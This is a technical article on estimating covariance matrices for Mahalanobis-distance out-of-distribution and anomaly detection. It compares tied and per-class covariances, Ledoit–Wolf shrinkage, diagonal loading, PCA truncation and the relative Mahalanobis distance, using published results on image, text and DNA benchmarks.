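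Segmentation networks label every pixel of an image, so they provide far more feature vectors for estimating each covariance. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) fits one mean and one covariance per class and treats every pixel as an independent sample. Neighbouring pixels have similar features, though, so the effective number of samples is much smaller than the pixel count.

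### What DDU achieved on small images

DDU also changes how the network is trained, which makes it harder to judge the effect of the covariance. Mukhoti and colleagues want to prevent feature collapse, where a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same feature vectors as familiar ones. They use networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and train them with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances.

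Deep Deterministic Uncertainty includes ablations that separate the effect of the density from that of the training change. The table gives AUROC for the Wide-ResNet, averaged over 25 runs. The softmax columns use the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes.

| Training set | Unfamiliar set | Softmax, ordinary training | Density, ordinary training | Softmax, spectral normalisation | Density, spectral normalisation |
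|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.44% | 96.08% | 94.05% | 97.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.39% | 90.94% | 90.02% | 91.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.42% | 90.62% | 89.07% | 91.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.42% | 87.54% | 85.37% | 87.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 81.53% | 78.13% | 82.57% | 83.13% |

On CIFAR-10, where each class has enough images, the density beats the softmax by one to four points with either kind of training. It also comes close to an ensemble of five networks, which reached 97.73%, 92.13% and 90.06% on the same three tests. On CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, the density beats the softmax by ten points on house numbers but trails it by more than three on TinyImageNet. Spectral normalisation removes that deficit, but it also improves the softmax, so the density leads on TinyImageNet by only about half a point.

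The results for VGG-16, an older network without residual connections, are also consistent with the explanation based on image count. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, its density beat the softmax by about four points on all three unfamiliar sets. With training on CIFAR-100, the density was one to two points worse than the softmax, and its AUROC on TinyImageNet varied far more between runs. VGG-16 normally has 512 features on these datasets, slightly more than the 500 images in a CIFAR-100 class. But CIFAR-100 also has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and is harder to learn, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the covariance.

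The fitted Gaussians can also classify. On CIFAR-10, with ordinary training, they classified 95.86% of test images correctly, against 95.98% for the softmax. Their calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was nearly twice as large (4.13% against 2.29%). Mukhoti and colleagues therefore use the Gaussians only to measure how familiar an input is, and take the class probabilities from the softmax.

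### Separate against tied

In the conference version of the paper, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) compare the two kinds of covariance directly, which the results above do not. They replace the separate covariances with a tied one for a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and for two larger networks trained on ImageNet. Separate covariances had a significantly higher AUROC in all cases except when the unfamiliar images were the house numbers of SVHN, where the tied covariance did better.

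SVHN looks very different from CIFAR photographs, so a rough description of the CIFAR-10 features may be enough to detect it, and the tied covariance gives a more stable one. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain objects and animals much like those in CIFAR-10, so the shape of each class could matter more for detecting them. This explanation is plausible but untested. Switching to separate covariances also brings the log-determinant into the density, and the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the class shapes and how much from the log-determinant.

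### Regularized discriminant analysis

Statisticians met the same trade-off long before neural network features. Jerome Friedman's regularized discriminant analysis (1989) treats tied and separate covariances as the two ends of a scale and lets the data choose a point between them. In the notation used for the tied covariance, its estimate for class $c$ is

$$\hat\Sigma_c(\lambda)=\frac{(1-\lambda)N_c\hat\Sigma_c+\lambda N\hat\Sigma}{(1-\lambda)N_c+\lambda N},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1 .$$

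This is the separate covariance at $\lambda=0$ and the tied one at $\lambda=1$. In the one-dimensional example, $\lambda=0.5$ gives A a variance of about 3.7 and B a variance of about 6.3, and the point at 4 belongs to A again.

The weights include the number of images, so the tied covariance's share of the mixture differs from $\lambda$. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 of the 50,000 images, so the tied covariance supplies about half the mixture at $\lambda=0.01$ and 92% at $\lambda=0.1$. It is therefore worth searching small values of $\lambda$ closely on such data.

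If the tied covariance is invertible, any $\lambda$ above zero makes every class covariance invertible too. In directions where a class of 500 images shows no variance, its covariance gains some of the variance that the other classes have there, which is a better guess than an arbitrary $\varepsilon$. For cases where data are so scarce that even the tied estimate is unstable, Friedman added a second parameter that shrinks the result towards a multiple of the identity matrix.

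Friedman chose both parameters by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out part of the training data and picking the values that gave the fewest classification errors. Classification error is not an ideal criterion for OOD detection, because it depends on the boundaries between classes and is a weak measure of the density far from them. The average log density of held-out features would suit OOD detection better, and it too can be computed without OOD inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues compared only the two ends of the scale, so an intermediate covariance might have beaten both.

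### ImageNet

ImageNet has a thousand classes with at most 1,300 training images each. The 50-layer ResNet that Mukhoti and colleagues trained on it normally has 2,048 features, so each class covariance matrix has about 2.1 million free entries, or 2.1 billion across all classes. The feature vectors of one class, centered on their mean, span at most 1,299 dimensions. No class covariance therefore has an inverse, and something must be added to its diagonal before the density can be computed.

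DDU nevertheless beat its competitors there on two ResNets. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-O, a set of images from classes outside the training set, chosen because an ordinary ResNet-50 assigns them to familiar classes with high confidence. On the ResNet-50, the conference paper reports an AUROC of 71.29% for DDU, 51.42% for softmax entropy and 62.43% for the better of two scores from an ensemble of three networks. DDU reached 73.12% on a wider ResNet but only 54.32% on VGG-16, where the ensemble scored higher. The 2021 preprint reported lower AUROCs for DDU on the two ResNets, 59.44% and 63.15%, although the networks' accuracies are the same in both versions.

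The softmax result is near chance largely because of how ImageNet-O was built, so the 20-point lead over it is weak evidence of how the method would do on other unfamiliar images. The lead over the tied covariance is more informative, and suggests that the distance from each class's own subspace is a useful signal even when the covariance is singular.

Müller and Hein (2025) are more pessimistic in *Mahalanobis++*. They write that Gaussian mixtures have worked in small-scale settings with modified training, such as spectral normalisation, but that adapting them to ImageNet as post-hoc detectors "has so far not been successful". The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other, because Mukhoti and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks themselves, while a post-hoc detector has to work on a network that somebody else has already trained. In any case, an AUROC of 71% would be a weak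 result for a detector in use.

Estimation error alone could cause much of the difficulty. SwinV2-B, an image network that Müller and Hein study closely, has 1,024 features, so 1,300 images of a class are barely enough to give an invertible covariance estimate. Even if the features were exactly Gaussian, new images of the class would have squared Mahalanobis distances averaging 4.7 times those of the training images. Müller and Hein find that the class covariances differ considerably in some networks, but they keep the tied covariance and change the features so that one matrix fits all classes better.

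## Industrial defect detection: shrinkage when images are fewer than dimensions

Factory inspection systems have to find defective products, but defects are rare and nobody can photograph every kind in advance. Normal products are easier to photograph, but a product may have only a few hundred images. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, 2020) fits Gaussians to image features under these conditions. Each product forms a single class, so there is no choice to make between tied and separate covariances. The difficulty is estimating one covariance matrix from fewer images than the features have dimensions.

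The experiments used MVTec AD, a public image dataset covering ten kinds of object, such as screws and transistors, and five textures, such as leather and wood. The training images show only normal items, with an average of about 240 images per category. The test images also include items with defects, many of them subtle.

### Borrowed features and one Gaussian per product

Rippel and colleagues used EfficientNet-B4, a classifier trained on ImageNet, without changing its weights. They extracted features at the end of nine successive stages, which they call levels, and averaged each feature map over all positions, as in the 2018 detector. For each product and level, they estimated a mean and a shrinkage covariance, and used the Mahalanobis distance as the score. They repeated the estimation on five folds of the training images and applied each fit to the product's test set.

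They also tried two simpler distances, the Euclidean distance to the mean and one that divides each feature by its own standard deviation but ignores correlations between features. The table gives AUROC averaged over products and folds.

| Distance | Level 7 | Level 9 | Sum over nine levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 82.9% | 83.3% | 75.3% |
| Variances only | 85.1% | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| Full covariance with shrinkage | 96.7% | 93.1% | 94.8% |

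At level 7, using the variances improves on Euclidean distance by about two points, and using the correlations adds more than eleven. The correlations are also the hardest to estimate. Level 7 has 272 features, so its covariance has 272 variances and 36,856 correlations, and 240 images are too few for the sample covariance to have an inverse.

To compare their method with other detectors, Rippel and colleagues added altered copies of the images to the training sets and summed the distances over all levels, so they didn't have to use test results to choose one. The AUROC was 95.2%, compared with 85.5% for the best earlier result they cite, from SPADE, which compares an image's features with those of its nearest normal neighbours. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, reached only 78.1% on the same EfficientNet features, so good features alone don't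 explain the result. An EfficientNet-B4 that they trained on labelled defects reached 96.3%, only about a point higher than the summed distances.

### Why an invertible sample covariance can still mislead

More images than features make the sample covariance invertible, but its eigenvalues can still be far off. Suppose the true covariance is the identity, so every direction has variance 1. For a large number of features $d$ and of samples $n$, a result from random matrix theory, the Marchenko–Pastur law, says that the sample eigenvalues spread over the range

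$$\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2\quad\text{to}\quad\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 .$$

If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance range from about 0.41 to 1.84 with 640 features and 5,000 samples. The smallest eigenvalue is the lowest sample variance over all possible directions, and in 640 dimensions some directions will have a low sample variance by chance. The Mahalanobis score then gives a deviation along the lowest-variance direction about 4.5 times the weight of an equally long deviation along the highest-variance direction, although the two are equally unusual. With 1,024 features and 1,300 samples, the eigenvalues range from 0.013 to 3.56, and the weights differ by a factor of about 280.

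These errors also raise the scores of new inputs. The sample eigenvalues still average about 1, but the score uses their inverses, and the average of the inverses is greater than 1 because small eigenvalues have such large ones. For Gaussian features, a new familiar input scores on average about

$$d\cdot\frac{n}{n-d-1}$$

instead of $d$, whatever the true covariance is. The factor is 1.15 for the Wide-ResNet's 640 features and 5,000 images per class, and 4.7 for SwinV2-B's 1,024 features and 1,300 images. Training inputs don't show this inflation, so the threshold has to come from held-out data.

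Rippel and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to set a threshold without held-out images. They chose an acceptable false alarm rate and used the chi-squared distribution to find the matching distance. For EfficientNet-B0, a smaller network with 192 features at level 7, they set the threshold at three standard deviations. This should have flagged 0.3% of normal images, but it flagged 99.8%.

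This failure is unsurprising given the inflation in squared distances. For 192 features and a false-positive rate of 0.3%, the chi-squared threshold is a squared distance of about 251, only 31% above the expected 192. If the covariance were estimated from 240 Gaussian samples without shrinkage, the squared distances of new normal images would average about five times the expected value. Shrinkage reduces this inflation, but what remained was evidently still far more than 31%.

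Rippel and colleagues then computed the covariance from altered copies of the training images, made over 100 passes through the data. They left out alterations that would look like a defect, such as rotating a transistor. A hundred altered copies of one image carry much less information than a hundred different images, and the same threshold still flagged 13.5% of normal images on EfficientNet-B0 and 44.7% on EfficientNet-B4, far above 0.3%.

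The AUROC gave little sign of any of this. On EfficientNet-B4 at level 7 it was 96.7% without the copies and 97.1% with them.

Thresholds from held-out scores do much better. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) scores the boxes an object detector draws around objects in an image. The method fits the Gaussian on half of the training images and ranks new scores against those of boxes from the other half. With a target of 5%, it flagged 4.9% of familiar boxes on the PASCAL-VOC photographs and 5.0% on the BDD100K driving scenes. The detector had been trained on both halves, so the second half was held out only from fitting the Gaussian.

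### Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage

Shrinkage corrects the eigenvalues by mixing the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a multiple of the identity:

$$\hat\Sigma_\rho=(1-\rho)\hat\Sigma+\rho\,m I,\qquad m=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{d},\qquad 0\le\rho\le1 .$$

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so $m$ is their average. Shrinkage changes each eigenvalue $\lambda$ to $(1-\rho)\lambda+\rho m$, which raises those below $m$ and lowers those above it. If $\rho$ and $m$ are positive, no eigenvalue stays at zero, so the matrix has an inverse. The eigenvectors don't change, so shrinkage doesn't correct any sampling error in their directions.

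For example, let the sample eigenvalues be 4, 1 and 0.01, with $\rho=0.1$. Their average is 1.67, so they become

$$0.9\cdot4+0.167=3.77,\qquad 0.9\cdot1+0.167=1.07,\qquad 0.9\cdot0.01+0.167=0.18 .$$

Shrinkage lowers the weight on the third direction, which is the inverse of its eigenvalue, from 100 to 5.7. A deviation of 0.5 in that direction added 25 to the squared distance before shrinkage and adds 1.4 after it. The weights on the other two directions barely change.

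Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf (2004) derived a way to compute $\rho$ from the data. They look for the weight that minimises the expected squared error $E\lVert\hat\Sigma_\rho-\Sigma\rVert_F^2$, where $\Sigma$ is the true covariance and the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If $m$ is the true average variance, the error splits into two parts:

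$$\hat\Sigma_\rho-\Sigma=(1-\rho)(\hat\Sigma-\Sigma)+\rho\,(mI-\Sigma).$$

The first part is sampling error, which averages to zero. The second is the bias from pulling towards the identity. Let $\beta^2=E\lVert\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\rVert_F^2$ and $\alpha^2=\lVert\Sigma-mI\rVert_F^2$. The expected squared error is then $(1-\rho)^2\beta^2+\rho^2\alpha^2$, which is smallest at

$$\rho=\frac{\beta^2}{\alpha^2+\beta^2}.$$

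The denominator is the expected squared distance between the sample covariance and $mI$, so $\rho$ is the share of that distance that comes from sampling error. Both quantities have simple estimates. In the form that Lee, Park and Kang use, with $z_i$ now standing for a feature vector after subtracting its class mean,

$$\rho=\frac{\min(\bar\beta^2,\delta^2)}{\delta^2},\qquad \delta^2=\lVert\hat\Sigma-mI\rVert_F^2,\qquad \bar\beta^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert z_iz_i^\top-\hat\Sigma\rVert_F^2 .$$

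The covariance is the average of the matrices $z_iz_i^\top$, so their scatter around this average shows how much the estimate would change with a different sample. The formula doesn't need OOD data or a search over values. If the true covariance is the identity, $\alpha^2$ is zero and $\rho$ is close to 1, which removes nearly all of the spurious spread. With more samples $\beta^2$ shrinks, so $\rho$ tends to zero for any covariance that isn't a multiple of the identity.

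The weight $\rho$ is optimal for estimating the entries of the covariance matrix, but the score uses the inverse. If 4, 1 and 0.01 were the true variances of a Gaussian, the optimal $\rho$ would be about 0.1 with 44 samples. The sample variance in the third direction would typically be off by about a fifth, yet shrinkage would multiply it by nearly 18, to about 0.18. This adds little squared error because 0.18 is small next to 4, but the Mahalanobis score is very sensitive to it. If defects show up mainly in low-variance directions, shrinkage can weaken the signal as well as the noise.

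Rippel and colleagues used shrinkage throughout, so their results don't isolate its effect. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) applies their detector with the same kind of shrinkage and reports that shrinkage had little effect on overall performance. This is plausible when images are plentiful, because $\rho$ is then small. Results on text show a much larger effect when data are scarce.

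### Shrinkage against the pseudo-inverse

In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) studied chatbots that must recognise requests outside their range. The chatbot sorts requests into classes called intents, and a new customer may supply only five examples of each. The researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa, whose feature vectors have 768 entries, on these examples.

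When a covariance matrix has no inverse, one can use the pseudo-inverse instead. It inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and gives zero weight to every direction in which the training data don't vary. With 60 examples, at least 709 of the 768 directions get no weight, so an input can deviate along them by any amount without raising the score. Directions with small but nonzero eigenvalues still get very large weights.

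Talur and colleagues compared the pseudo-inverse with three alternatives: keeping only each feature's variance, shrinkage with a fixed $\rho=0.1$, and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The table gives the average AUROC over 20 runs, and its first column gives the number of examples used to estimate the covariance.

| Examples | Dataset | Pseudo-inverse | Variances only | Fixed shrinkage | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
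| 15 | ROSTD, 3 intents | 71.39% | 94.79% | 94.94% | 94.93% |
| 25 | SNIPS, 5 intents | 76.63% | 90.46% | 90.23% | 90.23% |
| 60 | ROSTD, 12 intents | 85.13% | 93.87% | 94.39% | 94.33% |
| 750 | CLINC150, 150 intents | 94.34% | 94.42% | 94.84% | 94.76% |
| 1,500 | CLINC150, 150 intents | 96.07% | 95.73% | 96.05% | 96.00% |

With 15 examples, shrinkage raises AUROC by more than 23 points over the pseudo-inverse. The gain falls to half a point with 750 examples and disappears with 1,500, which is about twice the number of features. The fixed $\rho$ and the Ledoit–Wolf $\rho$ give almost the same AUROC.

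On the smallest sets, using only the variances works about as well as shrinkage, whereas on MVTec AD it scored more than eleven points lower than shrinkage at level 7. This is probably because 15 or 60 examples are too few to estimate the correlations among 768 features well, so ignoring the correlations loses little. With 240 images and 272 features, the estimated correlations are noisy but already useful.

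Shrinkage only partly makes up for missing data. Talur and colleagues took their network trained on five examples per intent and computed the covariance from about 30,000 examples, which a real customer wouldn't have. On ROSTD with 12 intents, AUROC rose from 85.0% to 98.9%. Shrinkage with the original 60 examples recovers about two thirds of that gain. Most of the improvement from extra data came with the first 400 examples, so collecting a few hundred more familiar inputs may help more than any choice of estimator.

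### A fixed term on the diagonal

A simpler fix, often called diagonal loading, adds the same small number to every variance, as Fortuna's version of DDU does. Defard, Setkov and colleagues (2020) use it in *PaDiM* to locate defects within an image. They combine features from three layers, fit a separate Gaussian at every position of the image grid, and estimate each covariance as $\hat\Sigma+\varepsilon I$ with $\varepsilon=0.01$. With a ResNet-18, each feature vector has 448 entries, which is more than the number of images for most products.

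Shrinkage has the same effect as adding $\varepsilon I$, apart from an overall factor, because $\hat\Sigma_\rho$ is proportional to $\hat\Sigma+\frac{\rho m}{1-\rho}I$. But shrinkage adapts the added term to the size of the features and, in the Ledoit–Wolf version, to the amount of data. In the example with eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.01, adding 0.01 halves the weight on the third direction, from 100 to 50. If the features were ten times larger, the eigenvalues would be 400, 100 and 1, and adding 0.01 would change that weight by only 1%. A value of $\varepsilon$ that works on one network or layer may therefore do too little or too much on another, while shrinkage with a given $\rho$ has the same relative effect at any scale.

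### Dropping directions

One can also leave out some directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the eigenvectors of the covariance and usually keeps those with the largest variance. Rippel and colleagues tested this on the EfficientNet-B4 features. They also tested what they call negated PCA, which keeps only the directions with the smallest variance.

| Directions kept | Level 7 | Sum over nine levels |
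|---|---|---|
| All | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Largest, with 95% of the variance | 87.1% | 82.2% |
| Largest, with 99% of the variance | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Smallest, with 1% of the variance | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Smallest, with 0.1% of the variance | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Smallest, with 0.01% of the variance | 89.6% | 94.0% |

The directions that hold the last 1% of the variance detect defects better than all the others combined. At level 7, the last 0.01% of the variance lies in about 16 of the 272 directions on average. Those directions alone reach 89.6%, compared with 82.9% for the Euclidean distance over all features.

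Rippel and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a combination of features that hardly varies among normal screws can still change when a screw has a defect. Nothing in training on normal images alone would make a network represent such a combination, whereas a network trained on the varied images in ImageNet may already do so.

The small improvement in the sum over levels comes mostly from one texture, the grid. With the enlarged training sets, keeping only the last 1% raised the average AUROC from 95.2% to 95.8%. The grid rose from 81.7% to 89.7%, while the average over the other 14 products rose by about a tenth of a point. The larger result, that dropping low-variance directions hurts detection, doesn't depend on the grid in this way, since the loss appeared at every level of the network.

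Defard and colleagues found the same in their system. Reducing the 448 features to 100 by ordinary PCA lowered the AUROC for finding defective pixels from 97.1% to 93.5%, while choosing 100 features at random lowered it only to 96.7%.

Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, nevertheless recommend dropping the low-variance directions. They apply large CLIP-type image encoders, which learn from pictures and captions, to new classification tasks without further training. They expect a new task to use only some of the encoder's features and the unused ones to have variances near zero, so that dividing by those variances magnifies noise. Their method keeps the top directions that together hold 99% of the variance. It stops at 95% if the variances fall off slowly, meaning that the last direction needed to reach 95% still has at least 1% of the largest variance.

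Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested three encoders on four datasets, one of them microscope images of breast cancer, with near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. Their distance beat both the Euclidean and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 22 of the 24 averages. Different baselines may explain why this seems to contradict the result on defects. Rippel and colleagues dropped directions from a covariance with shrinkage, which had already limited the weight on the smallest variances. Bolluyt and Comaniciu compared against the plain inverse, where those weights can be enormous, so their test shows that dropping the directions is better than keeping them at full weight. Shrinkage might have helped as much or more. The inputs also differ, and a small defect on a familiar product may show up in directions that matter little for telling whole classes apart.

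The treatments lead to very different scores. For eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.01, they weight each direction in the squared distance as follows.

| Treatment | Variance 4 | Variance 1 | Variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inverse | 0.25 | 1 | 100 |
| Fixed term, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 0.25 | 0.99 | 50 |
| Shrinkage, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.27 | 0.94 | 5.7 |
| Keep the largest two | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep only the smallest | 0 | 0 | 100 |

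Shrinkage is the safest choice when nobody knows which directions the unfamiliar inputs will affect, because it keeps every direction and limits the most extreme weights. Several detectors from 2026 use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Lee, Park and Kang apply it to box features with 2,048 entries, and *MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) applies it to vectors joined from several layers. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) uses it for a text detector with 77 features, but warns that shrinkage has limits when the useful signal lies in high-variance directions.

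### Outliers in the training data

Shrinkage deals with too few samples, but outliers can also distort a covariance estimate. If 99 training values along one direction have variance 1 and one more lies 20 units from their mean, the variance of all 100 is about 5. A new input 4 units from the mean then adds about 3 to the squared distance instead of 16, so the outlier makes the detector much less sensitive in that direction.

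Robust estimators are designed to reduce the influence of such samples. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the minimum covariance determinant, which searches for the $h$ observations that occupy the least volume, as measured by the determinant of their covariance matrix, and estimates the mean and covariance from those alone. This suits agents whose recorded observations may already include corrupted ones, but not small datasets like MVTec AD, because when $h\le d$ every subset of $h$ observations has a covariance determinant of zero and the criterion can't distinguish between them.

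Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, keep all the training data and instead adjust the covariance for each new input. They divide every feature vector by its length, then take the part $z_r$ of the new vector $z$ that lies in the residual space, the directions with the smallest variance, and replace $\hat\Sigma$ with $\hat\Sigma-z_rz_r^\top$. They reason that outliers have inflated the variance in directions where unfamiliar inputs also lie, and that reducing it makes the distance more sensitive there.

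The algebra doesn't quite support this explanation. By the standard formula for the inverse of such a matrix, the new squared distance to a class mean $\mu_c$ is

$$(z-\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)-\frac{\big((z-\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}z_r\big)^2}{p-1},\qquad p=z_r^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}z_r .$$

If $p$ is below 1, the adjustment raises the distance, as intended. But Guo and colleagues measured $p$ on ImageNet networks and found it well above 1, where the adjustment can only lower the distance. The adjustment can still help if it brings the scores of familiar inputs closer together, and their plot for a network trained on CIFAR-100 shows narrower distributions with less overlap.

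The method beats the 2018 Mahalanobis score by a wide margin on some networks but not on others. The table gives AUROC averaged over six unfamiliar datasets. The middle column is for the Mahalanobis distance after dividing each vector by its length, the baseline against which Guo and colleagues measure their own additions.

| Network and training set | 2018 score | Length-normalised | Dynamic calibration |
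|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.90% | 95.19% | 96.83% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.56% | 89.47% | 92.38% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 68.36% | 82.49% | 87.43% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 94.27% | 92.51% | 94.27% |

On the first three networks, most of the gain appears in the middle column, before any dynamic adjustment. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, adjusting the covariance alone lowered AUROC from 89.47% to 88.05%. AUROC rose to 92.17% only when Guo and colleagues also measured the covariance around the class means, as Lee and colleagues had done in 2018. The adjustment itself helped most clearly on the ResNet-50, where applying it only in the residual space raised AUROC from 82.49% to 87.31%, even without class means. On the vision transformer, the full method only matched the 2018 score.

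## Relative Mahalanobis distance: which directions carry the signal

Shrinkage and PCA treat a direction in feature space according to its variance, whether or not the classes differ along it. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, use the class labels to decide which directions matter. They found that the plain Mahalanobis score often fails on near-OOD inputs, so they subtract a second distance computed without the labels.

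### A ratio of two densities

The method estimates the class means and the tied covariance $\Sigma$ as Lee and colleagues did in 2018. It then fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

$$R(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\;-\;(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

If $p_0$ is the density of the class-blind Gaussian, then

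$$\max_c\,\log\frac{p(z\mid c)}{p_0(z)}=-\tfrac12R(z)+\tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma_0}{\det\Sigma}.$$

The last term is a constant, so ranking inputs by $R$ is the same as ranking them by a likelihood ratio. The score is low when the input is much more probable under some class than under the class-blind Gaussian.

The ratio also works with other densities. Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with normalising flows, neural networks that learn a flexible density. Subtracting the class-blind log density raised AUROC from 76.10% to 78.34% with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data.

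### What the subtraction removes

The two covariances differ only by the scatter of the class means. For a training vector $z_i$ of class $c$,

$$z_i-\mu_0=(z_i-\mu_c)+(\mu_c-\mu_0).$$

Squaring this and averaging over the training data gives $\Sigma_0$. The cross terms vanish, because the deviations from a class mean sum to zero within the class, and what remains is

$$\Sigma_0=\Sigma+B,\qquad B=\sum_c\frac{N_c}{N}(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top .$$

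The $C$ vectors $\mu_c-\mu_0$, weighted by class size, also sum to zero, so they span at most $C-1$ dimensions.

Now whiten the features with $\Sigma$ and choose axes along the eigenvectors of the whitened $B$. Let $x_j$ be the input's coordinate on axis $j$, measured from the overall mean, and $m_{cj}$ the coordinate of class mean $c$. The class means have variance $b_j$ along this axis, in units of the variance within classes, so the class-blind variance is $1+b_j$. The score becomes

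$$R(z)=\min_c\sum_j\left[(x_j-m_{cj})^2-\frac{x_j^2}{1+b_j}\right].$$

If all class means agree along axis $j$, every $m_{cj}$ is zero and so is $b_j$. The bracket is then $x_j^2-x_j^2=0$ for every input. At most $C-1$ axes contribute to the score. For a Wide-ResNet with 640 features, that is at most 9 axes on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100.

The cancellation is also exact for estimated covariances, so the sampling errors that inflate ordinary Mahalanobis distances cancel along the other axes. Adding the same $\varepsilon$ to both diagonals preserves the cancellation, but shrinking the two matrices separately generally breaks it, because each gets its own weight and target.

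The remaining coordinates are those of linear discriminant analysis. They depend on $z$ only through the products $(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, which are differences between the linear class scores of the tied Gaussian classifier. Moving an input any distance in a direction that leaves these differences unchanged therefore does not change $R$.

The subtraction also makes the score rise less for outlying points where classes are poorly separated. Suppose two equally large classes have whitened means $-1$ and $1$, so that $b=1$. At the mean of the second class, $R=0-\tfrac12=-0.5$. At $x=3$, two standard deviations further out, $R$ is also $4-\tfrac92=-0.5$, although the plain distance has risen from 0 to 4.

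Ren and colleagues show the benefit in a simulation with 1,024 features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 within classes. Two classes have means at $-1$ and $1$ along the first feature, and the unfamiliar points are centred at $-3$ and $3$. Familiar and unfamiliar points have the same distribution along all other features. The unfamiliar centres lie eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to the squared distance. But random variation over 1,024 features gives the squared distance of familiar points a standard deviation of about 45, so the two groups overlap. The AUROC should therefore be about 83%. Ren and colleagues measured 83.13% with the plain Mahalanobis distance and 100% with the relative score.

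They attribute this to neither Gaussian fitting an unfamiliar point, which would make the difference between the two nearly zero. The calculation suggests a different reason. Along the first feature, the class-blind Gaussian has 17 times the variance of a class, so it gives an unfamiliar point a squared distance of about 8, while the class Gaussian gives 64. The difference is about 56, compared with an average of zero for familiar points.

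### Results on images, text and DNA

Ren and colleagues tested the score on pairs of similar datasets. The DNA data are sequences of 250 base pairs, with ten classes of bacteria for training and 60 other classes as unfamiliar inputs. CLINC contains chatbot requests, some of which fit none of the known intents. The table gives AUROC. The last column has gaps because networks without fine-tuning have no class probabilities.

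| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Network | Plain | Relative | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, pretrained only | 67.19% | 79.91% | – |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
| CLINC | BERT, pretrained only | 75.48% | 91.98% | – |
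| CLINC | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |
| DNA | Convolutional network | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
| DNA | BERT, pretrained only | 48.46% | 60.36% | – |
| DNA | BERT, fine-tuned | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |

The gains are large when the network has not been trained on the familiar classes. Fine-tuning removes these gains for the vision transformer and for CLINC, where the plain score is slightly better. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning deletes most of the features that don't separate the classes, so the subtraction would have little effect.

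In this table the relative score is always within 2.5 points of the softmax. This fits the derivation, since both depend on the features only through linear class scores. The gap was larger, however, when another pretrained image network, BiT, was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100. There the relative score reached 94.94% and the softmax 85.65%.

On DNA, the plain score got worse as training went on. With the convolutional network, its AUROC fell from 66.19% after 50,000 steps to 53.10% after 500,000, although test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%. The relative score improved along with accuracy and then levelled off, so it is the safer choice when there is no OOD data for choosing a stopping point. During BERT fine-tuning, however, the plain score peaked at 77.49%, above the relative score's final 72.04%.

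### Signal that doesn't help classification

A year earlier, Kamoi and Kobayashi had come to nearly the opposite conclusion. They split the principal components of the 512 features from a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 into the nine with the largest variance and the remaining 503. A classifier using only the first nine was right 94.1% of the time, as good as one using all of them. A classifier using only the other 503 was right 20.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

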